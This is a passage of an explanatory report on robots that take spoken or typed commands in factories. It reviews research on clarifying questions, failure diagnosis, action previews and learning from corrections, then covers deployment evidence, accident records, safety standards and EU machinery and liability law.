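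The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ease of answering, because no version of the method used information gain without the ranking. The new method's question also listed the choices ("the red, orange or white one?"), while a competing method's question about the same books was just about which colour. Listing the choices may have helped by itself.

In the bolt cell, the ranking would have no effect, because it only breaks ties and the part number has the highest gain. A simple fix would be to multiply each gain by the chance that the instructor can answer. If three instructors in ten knew the part number and nine in ten knew the thread, the expected gains would be 0.6 and 1.35 bits, and the robot would ask about the thread. The ranking itself would also need replacing, because assembly workers deal with thread sizes all day, whereas strangers looking at a cup may not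 remember its size.

Another way to make answers easy is to ask only yes/no questions. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, did this with a simulated robot that searches a building for, say, one particular cabinet. The robot works as follows:

1. It explores until it has found about five cabinets.
2. It picks out the two that are most alike.
3. It looks for a feature that those two share and the others lack, such as a metal surface.
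4. It asks whether the right cabinet has that feature, and drops the cabinets that don't fit the answer.
5. It repeats the comparison until one cabinet is left.

An earlier method asked open questions about each cabinet as the robot came across it. The yes/no method roughly doubled the earlier method's success rate, to between 17% and 28% across three sets of tests, and cut the total length of the user's answers from more than 100 word pieces to about four. The success rates are low partly because the robot also had to find its way around an unfamiliar building. In these tests, a language model with a picture of the target played the user. Kwon and colleagues also ran two studies with people, who preferred yes/no questions to open ones and preferred to get them together instead of throughout the search.

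A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, so the robot needs two questions to choose among four bins. Asking two questions may still be worthwhile in a noisy factory, because a worker can answer "Is it an M8?" with just "yes", which wouldn't answer "M6 or M8?" Speech recognisers handle one-word recordings badly, though, so two buttons might work better than a microphone.

### Scoring accuracy against questions

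A robot that asks about everything will make few mistakes and drive its instructor mad. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a single score for this trade-off, called clarification utility:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per command)

A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores 0.70. One that asks about every command and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 ÷ 2, or about 0.48. One that asks about one command in five and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75.

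Under this formula, one more question raises the score only if it improves the robot's chance of success on that command by more than the current score. Suppose the robot scores 0.75 and can't tell whether the instructor wants an M6 or an M8 bolt. Asking would raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 1. That gain of 0.5 is less than 0.75, so asking would lower the score and the robot does better by guessing. That may be acceptable in a household, where the wrong mug wastes a moment. A factory needs a score that counts a wrong bolt as worse than a question, as Derner's table of losses does.

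The robot that He and colleagues built helps a simulated person at home over several days. Before acting, it decides whether to ask about the person's general intention or the specific job, and it keeps the answers for later. Across ten simulated people, it helped more accurately than robots that always guessed from what they had observed. Keeping the answers may be more useful to a factory than the accuracy score, because an instructor could specify a bolt's thread once a shift instead of for every tray. But the robot would have to discard the stored answer when the line changes to another product, or it would keep fetching the old product's bolt without asking.

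### Wording a request for help

Sometimes the robot knows what the instructor meant but can't do it alone, and then the person has to understand the robot. In 2014 Stefanie Tellex and colleagues studied this with furniture-assembling robots that asked a person for help when, for example, a table leg was out of reach. Their method, inverse semantics, chose the request most likely to get the person to do the right thing. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of the method. At the simplest, the robot makes the same request whatever has gone wrong. At the next, it picks words that match the action it needs, such as "Hand me the table leg". The third applies Frank and Goodman's reasoning from the speaker's side. The robot also predicts how the listener will interpret its words, so if two legs are in view it asks for "the white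 table leg on the black table".

The 2014 method assumed one kind of listener. Ekpo and colleagues, who include Tellex, used an online game with 240 participants to test what happens when listeners know different things. One person wrote a help request on the robot's behalf, and others had to act on it but couldn't ask questions. "Expert" listeners saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, while "novices" did the same task without it. In the repair task, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", so nobody could know them already.

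Experts succeeded in 76.2% of trials and novices in 47.9%, even though the people writing the requests had been warned that a listener might lack information. In the repair task, novices did better when requests gave a part's colour or shape as well as its name. Listeners who had to fetch an object from another room could find some of the missing information by looking around.

Three language models then wrote 24 requests, which 70 people tried to follow. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%. The researchers warn against concluding that models write better requests, because they collected the two sets of results separately.

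The same gap is likely in a factory whenever a temporary worker replaces the usual operator. Someone who knows the cell will understand a robot's request to "refill the M8s", but for a newcomer the robot could add that the M8s are in the blue box and about as thick as a pencil. The longer request takes up a few more seconds of an experienced operator's time, so ideally the robot would adapt its requests to whoever is on shift.

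### Asking what went wrong

After a failure, the robot often doesn't know what to ask for. A bolt that slips out of the gripper may be oily or heavier than expected, or the grip may have been too weak. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated thousands of failures, so they knew the true cause of each one, and tested how well software could identify it from the robot's sensor data. The best software they trained identified the cause of a dropped object 55% of the time from camera images and 99% of the time from the forces at the wrist and gripper. When the robot couldn't find the object because something hid it or the light was dim, the software identified the cause from images 91% of the time.

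A robot that has dropped a bolt should therefore check its own force readings before it interrupts anyone. Pathak and Krishna tested whether six vision-language models, small enough to run on a company's own computers, could identify the cause of a drop. From images alone, none did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would be right 40% of the time. With the force readings written out as ten lines of text, four of the six beat 40%, but the best reached only 54%.

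In the next test, the models could ask one question of a script that stood in for a person, and four of them then identified the cause 70% to 81% of the time. That result depends almost entirely on the script, which named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a vague reply 15% of the time and was wrong 5% of the time. A real instructor might not know why a bolt slipped, since most of the evidence is in the forces.

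The script was also unusually easy to understand, because it described the cause in the same words as the model's list of options. When Pathak and Krishna replaced the scripted replies with more natural ones, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's score fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Two others hardly changed. One model took "only half of it is visible", which describes a partly hidden object, to mean that the instruction had used the wrong name for the object.

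The models were poor at deciding when to ask. Pathak and Krishna told them what a question would cost, from 1 to 10 times the cost of trying again. A sensible rule would produce fewer questions as that cost rises, but three models asked every time or nearly every time at every cost. The two models whose questions the researchers analysed most closely never asked an open question about what had gone wrong. They mostly asked the person to confirm a cause they already favoured, and a busy instructor may just agree. The study did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

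### Getting from the question to a repair

In *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, Kumar and Edan (2025) tested error explanations with a cobot that sorted cubes onto shelves by the code printed on each one. They deliberately caused two errors, a cube with an unknown code and a cube out of reach. The robot first announced only "Error occurred". If the user then typed a question asking what the error was, the robot described it more fully, and if the user asked why it had happened, the robot gave a reason.

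One design gave a short answer when the user asked "why". The other gave a complete answer, explaining that the robot couldn't reach the item because it was outside the camera's view and that the user should move it inside the square. Five of ten participants resolved the error with the first design and eight of ten with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both designs made the user ask for information the robot already had. The robot could have started with "Please move the cube inside the square" and given the reason only if asked.

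In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot called MICoBot and a person divide up the steps of a job by talking, and either can start the conversation. For each step, the software estimates how long the robot would take, with a large penalty if it is likely to fail. It also estimates how long the person would take, multiplies that by 10 because human time is worth more, and divides by the probability that the person will agree to help. Suppose fetching a screwdriver would take the robot 100 seconds and the person 8. If the person always helps, their adjusted time is 80 seconds, so the robot asks them to fetch it. If they agree only half the time, it is 160 seconds, so the robot fetches the screwdriver.

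Eighteen people each did one of three jobs twice, once with MICoBot and once with a language model that had the same information but no estimates of what the robot could do. Six of them tried the job closest to factory work, assembling a toy car with a power drill, which involved several steps the robot couldn't perform. Two of the six attempts with MICoBot failed, as did all six with the language model.

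The causes of those failures complicate the comparison. Yu and colleagues list three errors in the MICoBot trials, one of which the participant corrected. The robot failed to let go of the drill, the software misinterpreted a participant's remark, and one participant refused to continue without something that was outside the plan. Of the language model's six failures, two happened because objects fell off the table and two because the robot couldn't find the right spot with the camera. Better conversation wouldn't have directly prevented those four. The other two came from the division of work or the conversation itself, when the robot gave itself a job it couldn't do or got stuck in a conversational loop.

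MICoBot also succeeded by having people do more of the work. In the toy-car job, participants did 60% of the steps and spent about 197 seconds on them, compared with 5% and 21 seconds with the language model. All six still preferred MICoBot. In a factory, the benefit would depend on whether the worker would otherwise be idle for those three minutes. An experimenter used a laptop to approve every physical movement, so the trials don't show how safe the system would be without that check.

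In one of the conversations, a participant and the robot never resolved a misunderstanding. While packing a gift box, the participant wanted to smooth the tissue paper under a toy car and asked the robot to hold the car up. The robot asked for help with the lid. The participant repeated the request, and the robot replied that it couldn't wrap the ribbons. The participant then gave up and put the lid on. The software could discuss who would do each step of a fixed plan, but holding the car wasn't one of the steps. The robot didn't tell the participant that it couldn't hold the car, which a person would have done.

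### Showing the robot's choice before it moves

A question helps only if the robot detects that it might be wrong. When a tray hides the right bolt from its camera, the robot can reach for the wrong one with complete confidence. A preview can catch that mistake because the instructor checks the robot's plan. The simplest preview is text, but users of the Toshiba system still approved some wrong plans after reading them.

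In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested a way of previewing a robot's actions without text. Their robot, built at the Honda Research Institute in Germany, has a movable head with two eyes drawn on a screen. The eyes turn towards the object the robot is about to pick up, then towards the place where it will put it. In the version being tested, each pupil also shows a small picture of that object or place, like a reflection.

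Thirty-three people, mostly students and researchers, gave the robot commands such as "put the red bottle onto the red plate". In two out of three trials the robot made a planned mistake, either picking up the wrong object or heading for the wrong plate, and people had to say "stop" to halt it. Nobody told them what the eyes were for. When the eyes showed reflections, people stopped wrong actions after an average of 9.47 seconds, compared with 10.32 seconds with plain eyes, and rated the robot as much easier to understand.

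The saving of 0.85 seconds would matter in joint assembly, because an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second covers about 21 centimetres in that time. The potential saving was much larger. When the robot had picked the wrong plate, its eyes turned to that plate long before its arm did, and a few people stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier than anyone managed with plain eyes. Most of the others seemed to notice the eyes but wait for the arm to confirm the choice. This was reasonable, because a robot may look at a plate it is not going to use. A little practice, or one sentence of explanation, might lead people to stop it sooner.

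Both versions of the robot looked at their targets, so the experiment measured the benefit of the reflections, not of gaze itself. The bolt cell would also be a harder test than bottles and plates. The software scales each picture to fit the pupil, about 2.5 centimetres across, so an M6 bolt and an M8 bolt would look almost the same.

Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, propose that an augmented-reality headset should draw the robot's plan onto the workspace. If a person looks at a part, points and says "move this to the left bin", the headset would combine the speech with the gaze and gesture, then mark the part, bin and path that the robot had chosen. The person could approve the plan, drag the path away from their own work area or pick a different target. In principle, this would clarify "left", "this" and "a little"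 in one step, because the person could see on the bench how the robot had interpreted each term.

The paper proposes this but reports no trial. Grubert and colleagues treat gaze and gesture as uncertain evidence of what someone wants, because people look at many things they don't intend to use. They also warn against filling the workspace with a dense display. In their assembly scenario, the worker is busy and checks on the robot only now and then. If people hesitate over a preview they are watching, as they did with the eyes, they will often miss one that appears while they are looking elsewhere. The robot could wait for approval before every movement, but that adds a turn to every command, including the great majority it would have got right.

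### Learning from a correction

To avoid repeating a mistake that an instructor has corrected, a robot has to remember the correction and work out what it was about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior (2026)*, by researchers at MIT and New York University, describes a method for this called FLEX. The robot scores each possible path by adding up weighted features, such as the distance from the table or from a bowl. It learns the weights from demonstrations and changes the list of features based on what the instructor says.

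In the researchers' example, a robot carrying coffee passes over a laptop and the user objects, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then edits the list in three steps:

1. **Add.** It checks whether the list already covers the complaint. If not, it adds "distance from the laptop" and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalize.** It infers the intention behind the complaint, and widens the new feature from the laptop to all electronic devices.
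3. **Mask.** It goes through the list and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance from the bowl.

The first test used a simple simulated grid, where the robot had to avoid things such as hot appliances or lava. A score of 1 meant the best possible path and 0 the worst. In the case that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99, a language model that rewrote the whole list in one go scored 0.78, and an earlier method that could only add features scored 0.69. FLEX's lowest score was 0.91, in the case where the only edit needed was to generalize.

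The researchers then asked 12 volunteers to type corrections to a simulated arm. They used a simulation because some of the rival methods made the real arm move erratically. The volunteers rated FLEX above the add-only method for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences, but didn't find it significantly easier to use. Separately, the researchers combined the volunteers' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the right preferences.

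FLEX learns which things matter but not how much they matter. It does not distinguish "stay away from the laptop" from "stay even further away", so it offers little help with vague commands.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) deals with corrections that leave out the object. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from how they act. In the paper's example, a user guides a robot arm along a curved path by hand and says only "Stay away". A language model compares that path with the shortest one between the same two points. If the path bends round a laptop, the model rewrites the command as "Stay away from the laptop". The model then marks which of the robot's measurements are relevant to this command, and the training penalises the robot if its preferences shift when an irrelevant measurement changes.

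In simulation, the rewritten command was right 76.4% of the time. The test covered only three objects and one preference at a time, so a cluttered bench would probably be harder. When Hwang and colleagues gave clear commands, an earlier method that used language more simply needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as theirs. They also tested their method, without further training, on 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real arm. The paths it chose in that test fell short of the ideal by 45% less than the earlier method's did.

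In simulation, the method did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A technician might accept guiding the arm five times during setup, but a worker holding the other end of a part would not. The rewritten command is a short sentence, so the robot could read it back and let the instructor catch mistakes, which occur in about a quarter of rewrites. Hwang and colleagues suggest interactive feedback of this kind as future work.

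### When a correction spreads too far

FLEX's most useful step is also its riskiest, because the language model can apply a correction too broadly. If a flange in the bolt cell has wet sealant on it and the instructor says, "Keep the gripper off that flange," the model might extend this to all flanges, and the robot would then avoid flanges it is supposed to pick up. If the instructor rejects one bag of M8s with damaged threads, the robot might stop using M8s from any bag. In both cases the robot does what the instructor wants at first. The mistake appears later, on another part and perhaps on another shift, when people may not connect it with the correction.

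The published tests check this only in part. The kitchen grid included a fridge, which would presumably have exposed a rule wrongly extended from hot appliances to all appliances. But the researchers chose the preferences in advance, and most were common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a candle away from paper. The volunteers had to correct the robot to match those preferences, not their own. The researchers acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Factories have many of these, such as a rule about one supplier's bolts that makes sense only to people who know about the bad batch.

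Masking can go wrong in the same way. If the language model marks the distance from a person's hands as irrelevant to a complaint about sealant, the robot may stop accounting for it. Corrections therefore shouldn't be able to change limits that protect people.

For the rest, a short question would remove much of the risk. Asking "Just this flange, or all of them?" takes a few seconds and distinguishes well between the possible meanings. FLEX names each feature in words, so the robot could also show a technician its current list of features at the end of a shift, with the remark that led to each one.

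### What each method costs and catches

| Method | What it asks of the instructor | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-chosen question | A word or two, at a moment the robot picks | Ambiguous commands | Mistakes the robot is sure about, such as "tray nine" for "tray one" |
| A request for help | Stopping other work, sometimes for minutes | Infeasible commands, slips | A wrong bolt that the robot believes is right |
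| Gaze with reflections | Watching the robot's face | Wrong object, wrong place | Look-alike parts, small distances |
| Augmented-reality preview (untested proposal) | Wearing a headset and checking the plan | Also vague commands and wrong frames of reference | Look-alike parts, anything the instructor doesn't check |
| FLEX | One sentence after a wrong movement, plus demonstrations | Right words but wrong goal, on later jobs as well | "A bit further", unusual preferences |
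| Masked IRL | Guiding the arm by hand, several times per preference | Commands that leave out the object or the relation | About a quarter of the missing words, if nobody checks |

Questions and previews complement each other. Questions take none of the instructor's time until the robot is uncertain, but they can't catch a mistake when the robot is not. Previews work in both cases, but the instructor has to check one for every command. When an M6 looks like an M8, a question about thread size is exactly right, while a preview is nearly useless unless it gives the thread size in words. A preview works better for a misheard tray number, because the robot has no reason to ask and the instructor can see the arm heading for the wrong end of the row.

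Instructors also have more time to help the robot in some situations than in others. At a changeover, a technician can spend twenty minutes guiding the arm and reading the rules it has inferred, and the whole shift benefits. In joint assembly, the instructor can spare only a word or a glance. During an overnight routine, no instructor is there to answer a question or watch a preview, so if the robot has inferred too broad a rule from a correction, it will follow that rule until morning.

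## What working factories, accident records and safety rules show

Robot makers now advertise that anyone on the shop floor can set up a routine by talking. FANUC, a Japanese company and one of the largest makers of industrial robots, describes two such systems. The first, in FANUC's *Generative AI × Robots*, turns spoken commands in Japanese, English, Chinese and other languages into Python programs, which the robot runs while it monitors its surroundings. In FANUC's examples, the robot rolls a die and puts it in the position that matches the number shown, or stacks a die on another of a given colour. Tasks like these need "if this, then that" logic, so generating the program saves a programmer time. But dice of different colours are easy to tell apart, and a misplaced die does no harm.

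The second system uses Google's Gemini Enterprise as an agent that combines voice or text instructions with camera images. According to FANUC's *Initiatives with Google*, it accurately interprets the intent behind "ambiguous" instructions. That is plausible if FANUC means loosely worded instructions, but if someone asks for "a bolt", a picture of three full bins won't show which bin they mean. FANUC doesn't say whether the system asks clarifying questions, and it gives no error rate and names no factory that uses either system every day.

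FANUC America's March 2026 press release, *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies*, promises that spoken instructions will shorten setup and let employees without programming skills adjust a process. It reports that visitors to a Tokyo trade fair saw the new simulation tools, but gives no release date for the voice feature.

### How many robots take spoken commands

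The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts industrial robots but doesn't publish a figure for those that take commands in ordinary language. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, puts the number in operation at 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most of these are probably conventional arms running fixed programs. Mint's *Can AI robots fix manufacturing’s toughest automation problems?* noted in February 2026 that not all installed robots use AI, and that manufacturers increasingly use it for jobs such as predicting maintenance and inspecting parts, neither of which requires natural-language commands.

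There are few humanoid robots, although they get much of the publicity about talking machines. The Lithuanian news site diena.lt reports that customers worldwide bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, less than one for every 85 industrial robots installed. Many were bought to generate training data for AI models, and the carmakers testing them use fewer than ten.

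*Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi*, from People's Daily Online, describes a trial of 11 humanoid robots at a Dongfeng vehicle plant in Liuzhou, southern China. The robots go to their stations when their instructor gives a command. They practise moving bins and sorting parts in a 200-square-metre training area, and haven't yet joined the regular lines. The command seems to start a rehearsed routine, which is much easier for a robot than interpreting a new sentence. At a separate training centre in the city, a trainer explains that a robot doesn't already understand "pick up", so people have to teach it every step.

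The public evidence supports the claim that language-commanded robots exist as demonstrations, trials and advertised products, but it doesn't establish that any production line depends on them every day. Some lines may, since manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep their methods private, but a firm with a good record would also have reason to publicise it.

### Repetition against changeovers

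Sceptics argue that production needs near-perfect repetition and that conversation adds nothing to it. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports experts' warning that such robots may not deliver the efficiency their supporters claim. A robot that fits one part every ten seconds for 16 hours a day completes 5,760 cycles. If it interpreted a sentence afresh each time and got one in a thousand wrong, it would make about six mistakes a day. Even the best laboratory results for generated robot code have error rates far above one in a thousand, while a conventional program avoids these mistakes because it doesn't interpret sentences.

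Supporters reply that the technician gives the command only once, at the changeover, and the robot then repeats a saved program like any other robot. Writing that program is the bottleneck, and it gets worse as products vary more. The federation expects easier programming and system integration to cut the cost of deployment and attract new kinds of customers, and Mint describes manufacturers whose parts now come in slight variations.

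Which side is right depends mostly on how often a line changes over. Suppose conventional programming takes four hours, instructing the robot by voice and checking the result takes one, and a faulty program that passes the checks causes the loss of 20 hours of production. Voice instruction saves three hours per changeover, so it is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a faulty program passing the checks by less than 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. A workshop that changes over twice a day would save six hours a day, while a car-body line that changes over once a year would save three hours a year, which would hardly justify buying the equipment.

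A robot that interprets each command separately makes scattered mistakes, while one that misreads a changeover command repeats the same mistake 5,760 times a day. Measuring the first finished part takes little effort and catches most of these repeated errors. It misses those that don't change the part's appearance or measurements, such as a bolt in the wrong grade of steel, and Dijkstra's objection is strongest for these.

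### When robots hurt people

A misread command can also injure someone, and accident records suggest that this would be most likely during maintenance. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Larry Layne (2023) of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched the national census of workplace deaths and found 41 cases. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the person. Many of the people struck this way were maintaining the robot.

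According to the technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup, repair or adjustment, not during normal operation. A fence normally keeps people away from a conventional arm, but these jobs bring someone within its reach, often while the arm is doing something unusual. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor against a metal plate while he was helping to set up the robot.

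This matters for language interfaces because setup is the job their makers most want to simplify. If more employees can adjust a robot without a programmer, more people will stand close to an arm during setup, when arms have been most dangerous. They will also have less training in what can go wrong.

There appears to be no public record of a factory injury that investigators traced to a misread natural-language command. In the closest documented case, from November 2023, a robot at a produce plant in South Korea crushed a man who was checking its sensor. Police suspected that the robot had failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was lifting. Nobody had given it a spoken command, but a robot that takes such commands could make the same mistake even when the command is clear.

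The lack of recorded injuries from language-commanded robots is weak evidence that they are safe, partly because there are so few of them. Layne's total averages about 1.6 deaths a year. If roughly 150,000 robots were working in the United States on average over that period, that is about one death a year per 100,000 robots. At ten times that rate, a thousand language-commanded robots would cause about one death in ten years.

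Accident records could also fail to show that a misread command was the cause. US statistics classify an injury by the event, such as "struck by", and the object that caused it. Layne found the robot deaths by searching for keywords, and a misread command would show up only if someone had written it into the description of the accident. Employers supply much of that information. They must notify OSHA of injuries that lead to hospital admission, amputation or the loss of an eye, and Sanders, Şener and Chen found 77 robot accidents in those reports for 2015 to 2022 (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2024). Unless the robot saves transcripts, the employer may not know that the robot misheard "nine". Volkswagen first attributed the Baunatal death to human error, and an investigator could easily do the same when an instructor appears to have said the wrong thing.

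Near misses and wrong parts are even less visible. A part in the wrong tray injures nobody, so it appears at most in a company's private quality records. European law requires member states to report to the European Commission every five years on accidents and serious near misses involving listed categories of machinery, and on other categories they are concerned about. The list includes circular saws and vehicle lifts but not robots that take spoken commands.

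### Protections that work without understanding the command

The main protections around a robot arm rely on measurements of the arm and of the people near it, so they work the same way whether or not the software has understood "tray 1" correctly. ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets out most of them. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete cells and applications, including those where people and robots share a space.

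When a technician teaches a robot by hand inside its reach, the arm normally moves in a reduced-speed mode, at no more than 250 millimetres a second. The technician also holds a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, either of which a frightened person may do. An instructor who gives spoken commands in this mode still has to hold the switch. That removes part of the advantage of speech, but it also means that if the robot misunderstands a command and the instructor flinches, the arm stops.

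An emergency stop button halts the machine in every mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The emergency stop is only a backup, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. A spoken "stop" is a useful extra, but noise from presses can drown it out.

Separation monitoring uses scanners or cameras to slow or stop the arm when a person comes too close. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

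S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm takes to stop, B is its braking distance and C is an allowance for sensor error and for a hand reaching in. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20, or about 1.1 metres. Slowing the arm to 25 centimetres a second and stopping it in 0.1 seconds still leaves about 56 centimetres.

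A person and a robot can't stay that far apart while holding the same part, so joint assembly depends on a different protection, called power and force limiting. The arm is slow and weak enough that contact shouldn't injure anyone. Engineers check this for a particular gripper, part and movement, so a misunderstood command can undermine the protection. If they tested contact with a smooth plastic cover and the robot picks up a screwdriver by mistake, the same force on a pointed tip could cause a wound. A simple defence is to let the robot pick up only objects included in the safety assessment, whatever the instructor asks for.

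None of these measures detects a mistake that doesn't immediately hurt anyone. The arm can mistakenly put an M6 in tray 1 while moving slowly, gently and at a safe distance from everyone. It can also use the wrong screws for a whole batch, or tighten the right ones to the wrong torque, and the product may fail months later while a customer is using it. Factories catch these errors with tools such as barcode scans, screwdrivers that record torque, and bins that open only if they hold the part on the work order. A barcode scan at the bin would reliably catch the M8 mix-up without improving the robot's understanding of English.

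### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the safety requirements that machines must meet before they are sold or put into use in the EU. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. In January 2026 the machine-tool association CECIMO published a joint industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), asking for a delay to part of the regulation. An amending law in July changed other parts but not the starting date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, confirmed the date in August.

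The regulation's ergonomic principles, which designers must take into account to reduce fatigue and stress, include having a machine tell operators "what it is going to do and why". This applies only "where relevant", and only to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy. The regulation's 38 general definitions don't include "self-evolving". The term presumably covers a robot that rewrites its own preferences after each correction, but it may not cover a planner whose language model stays the same after installation, even though its instructor needs a preview just as much.

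A less noticed rule on control devices may be more useful. If one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display which action it will perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. A voice interface can trigger many actions, but the rule doesn't mention speech, so assessors would have to decide whether the interface counts as a control device. If it does, a robot might have to display "M6 to tray 1" before moving, whether or not its software learns.

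Several other requirements also bear on spoken commands:

| What the regulation requires | What it could mean for a robot that takes spoken commands |
|---|---|
| Only a deliberate action on a control made for the purpose may start the machine, with some exceptions for automatic operation | A radio or a conversation at the next bench must not set the arm moving |
| With a guard open or a protective device off, hazardous movements need a control that the operator keeps pressed, and linked sequences must not create hazards | One sentence must not launch a long routine while a technician stands inside the cell |
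| Errors in the control logic and foreseeable human errors must not create hazardous situations | An instructor who says "left" from the wrong side of the bench must not get hurt |
| Self-evolving systems must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct them | A correction about sealant must not extend the arm's reach |
| The machine must not drop or eject a part that it is holding | A timed handover like the Tampere arm's looks hard to justify |

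Another of the ergonomic principles is to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. Designs that rely on an instructor to watch the arm and catch every misreading fit poorly with this principle. A short preview when a choice has to be made requires much less concentration.

The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy for understanding commands. A robot could misunderstand a third of its commands and still comply, as long as no misunderstanding put anyone in danger. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, automate work or add convenience don't count. An ordinary voice interface would therefore usually fall outside the strictest AI rules, while AI that detects people in order to stop the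 arm would not.

According to EUROGIP, the amendment also moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's general AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

This division seems reasonable for preventing injuries, because separate safety functions protect people better than a language model could. It is less convincing when a misread command creates a hazard, for example if the robot picks up a sharper tool than the one in the safety assessment. The maker's risk assessment has to cover that case, because the classification of the AI software won't.

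### Who answers for a misread command

Responsibility for a misunderstood command depends on whether the mistake injured someone or only spoiled the product. When someone is injured, the instructor is usually the least responsible. Leaving out a bolt size or hesitating over a number is a foreseeable human error, and the Machinery Regulation requires designers to prevent such errors from creating a hazard. Workers also have duties under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, but these don't reduce the employer's responsibility. An instructor who deliberately disabled a scanner would be in a much weaker position.

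Employers have to assess workplace risks, train their staff and keep the protections working. They can also legally become manufacturers, because the regulation gives that status to anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A factory that buys a robot arm, connects a language model to it and builds its own bolt cell would therefore take on the manufacturer's duties, including the risk assessment.

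More often, the machine comes from an integrator, a company that combines arms, grippers and software into a working cell. The regulation generally treats a bare arm as partly completed machinery because it can't perform a specific job by itself. The integrator is then the manufacturer of the finished cell, while the arm's maker is responsible for the arm and for the instructions on incorporating it safely. FANUC would thus generally be responsible for the whole cell if it sold one under its own name, but only for the arm and its instructions if an integrator fitted the arm with its own speech software.

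Adding a voice interface to an existing cell is a harder case. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes over the manufacturer's duties for the part it affects. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards that involve changing the safety controls or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A software update that only makes the robot choose the wrong bolt more often would meet neither the second condition nor the third.

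Makers also have to work without finished standards for AI in machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must still assess risks using current technical standards, and should take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Published tests showing that a robot model fails when "stove" in a command is replaced with "hot plate" could therefore matter in court, because a maker who had ignored them would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

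A new EU product liability directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A person hurt by a defective robot can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the supplier of a defective software component may also be liable. The directive doesn't cover damage to property that a business uses only for professional purposes, so a factory can't use it to claim for a batch of pumps that its robot has spoiled.

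The contract between the factory and its supplier will usually decide who pays for that batch. Suppose the instructor asked for "a bolt" and the robot fitted M6 bolts all night. The supplier can argue that the command was incomplete. The factory can reply that FANUC, for example, advertises a system that interprets ambiguous instructions, and that a robot sold with that promise should have asked which bolt to use.

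Evidence will matter a great deal in such a dispute, but the law doesn't guarantee that any will exist. The regulation requires records of safety software and safety-related decisions, only so that authorities can check compliance. These records needn't include the instructor's words, the recogniser's transcript or the reason the planner chose M6. A factory that wants to know whether a mistake came from the operator, the microphone or the planner has to ask for those logs when it buys the robot.
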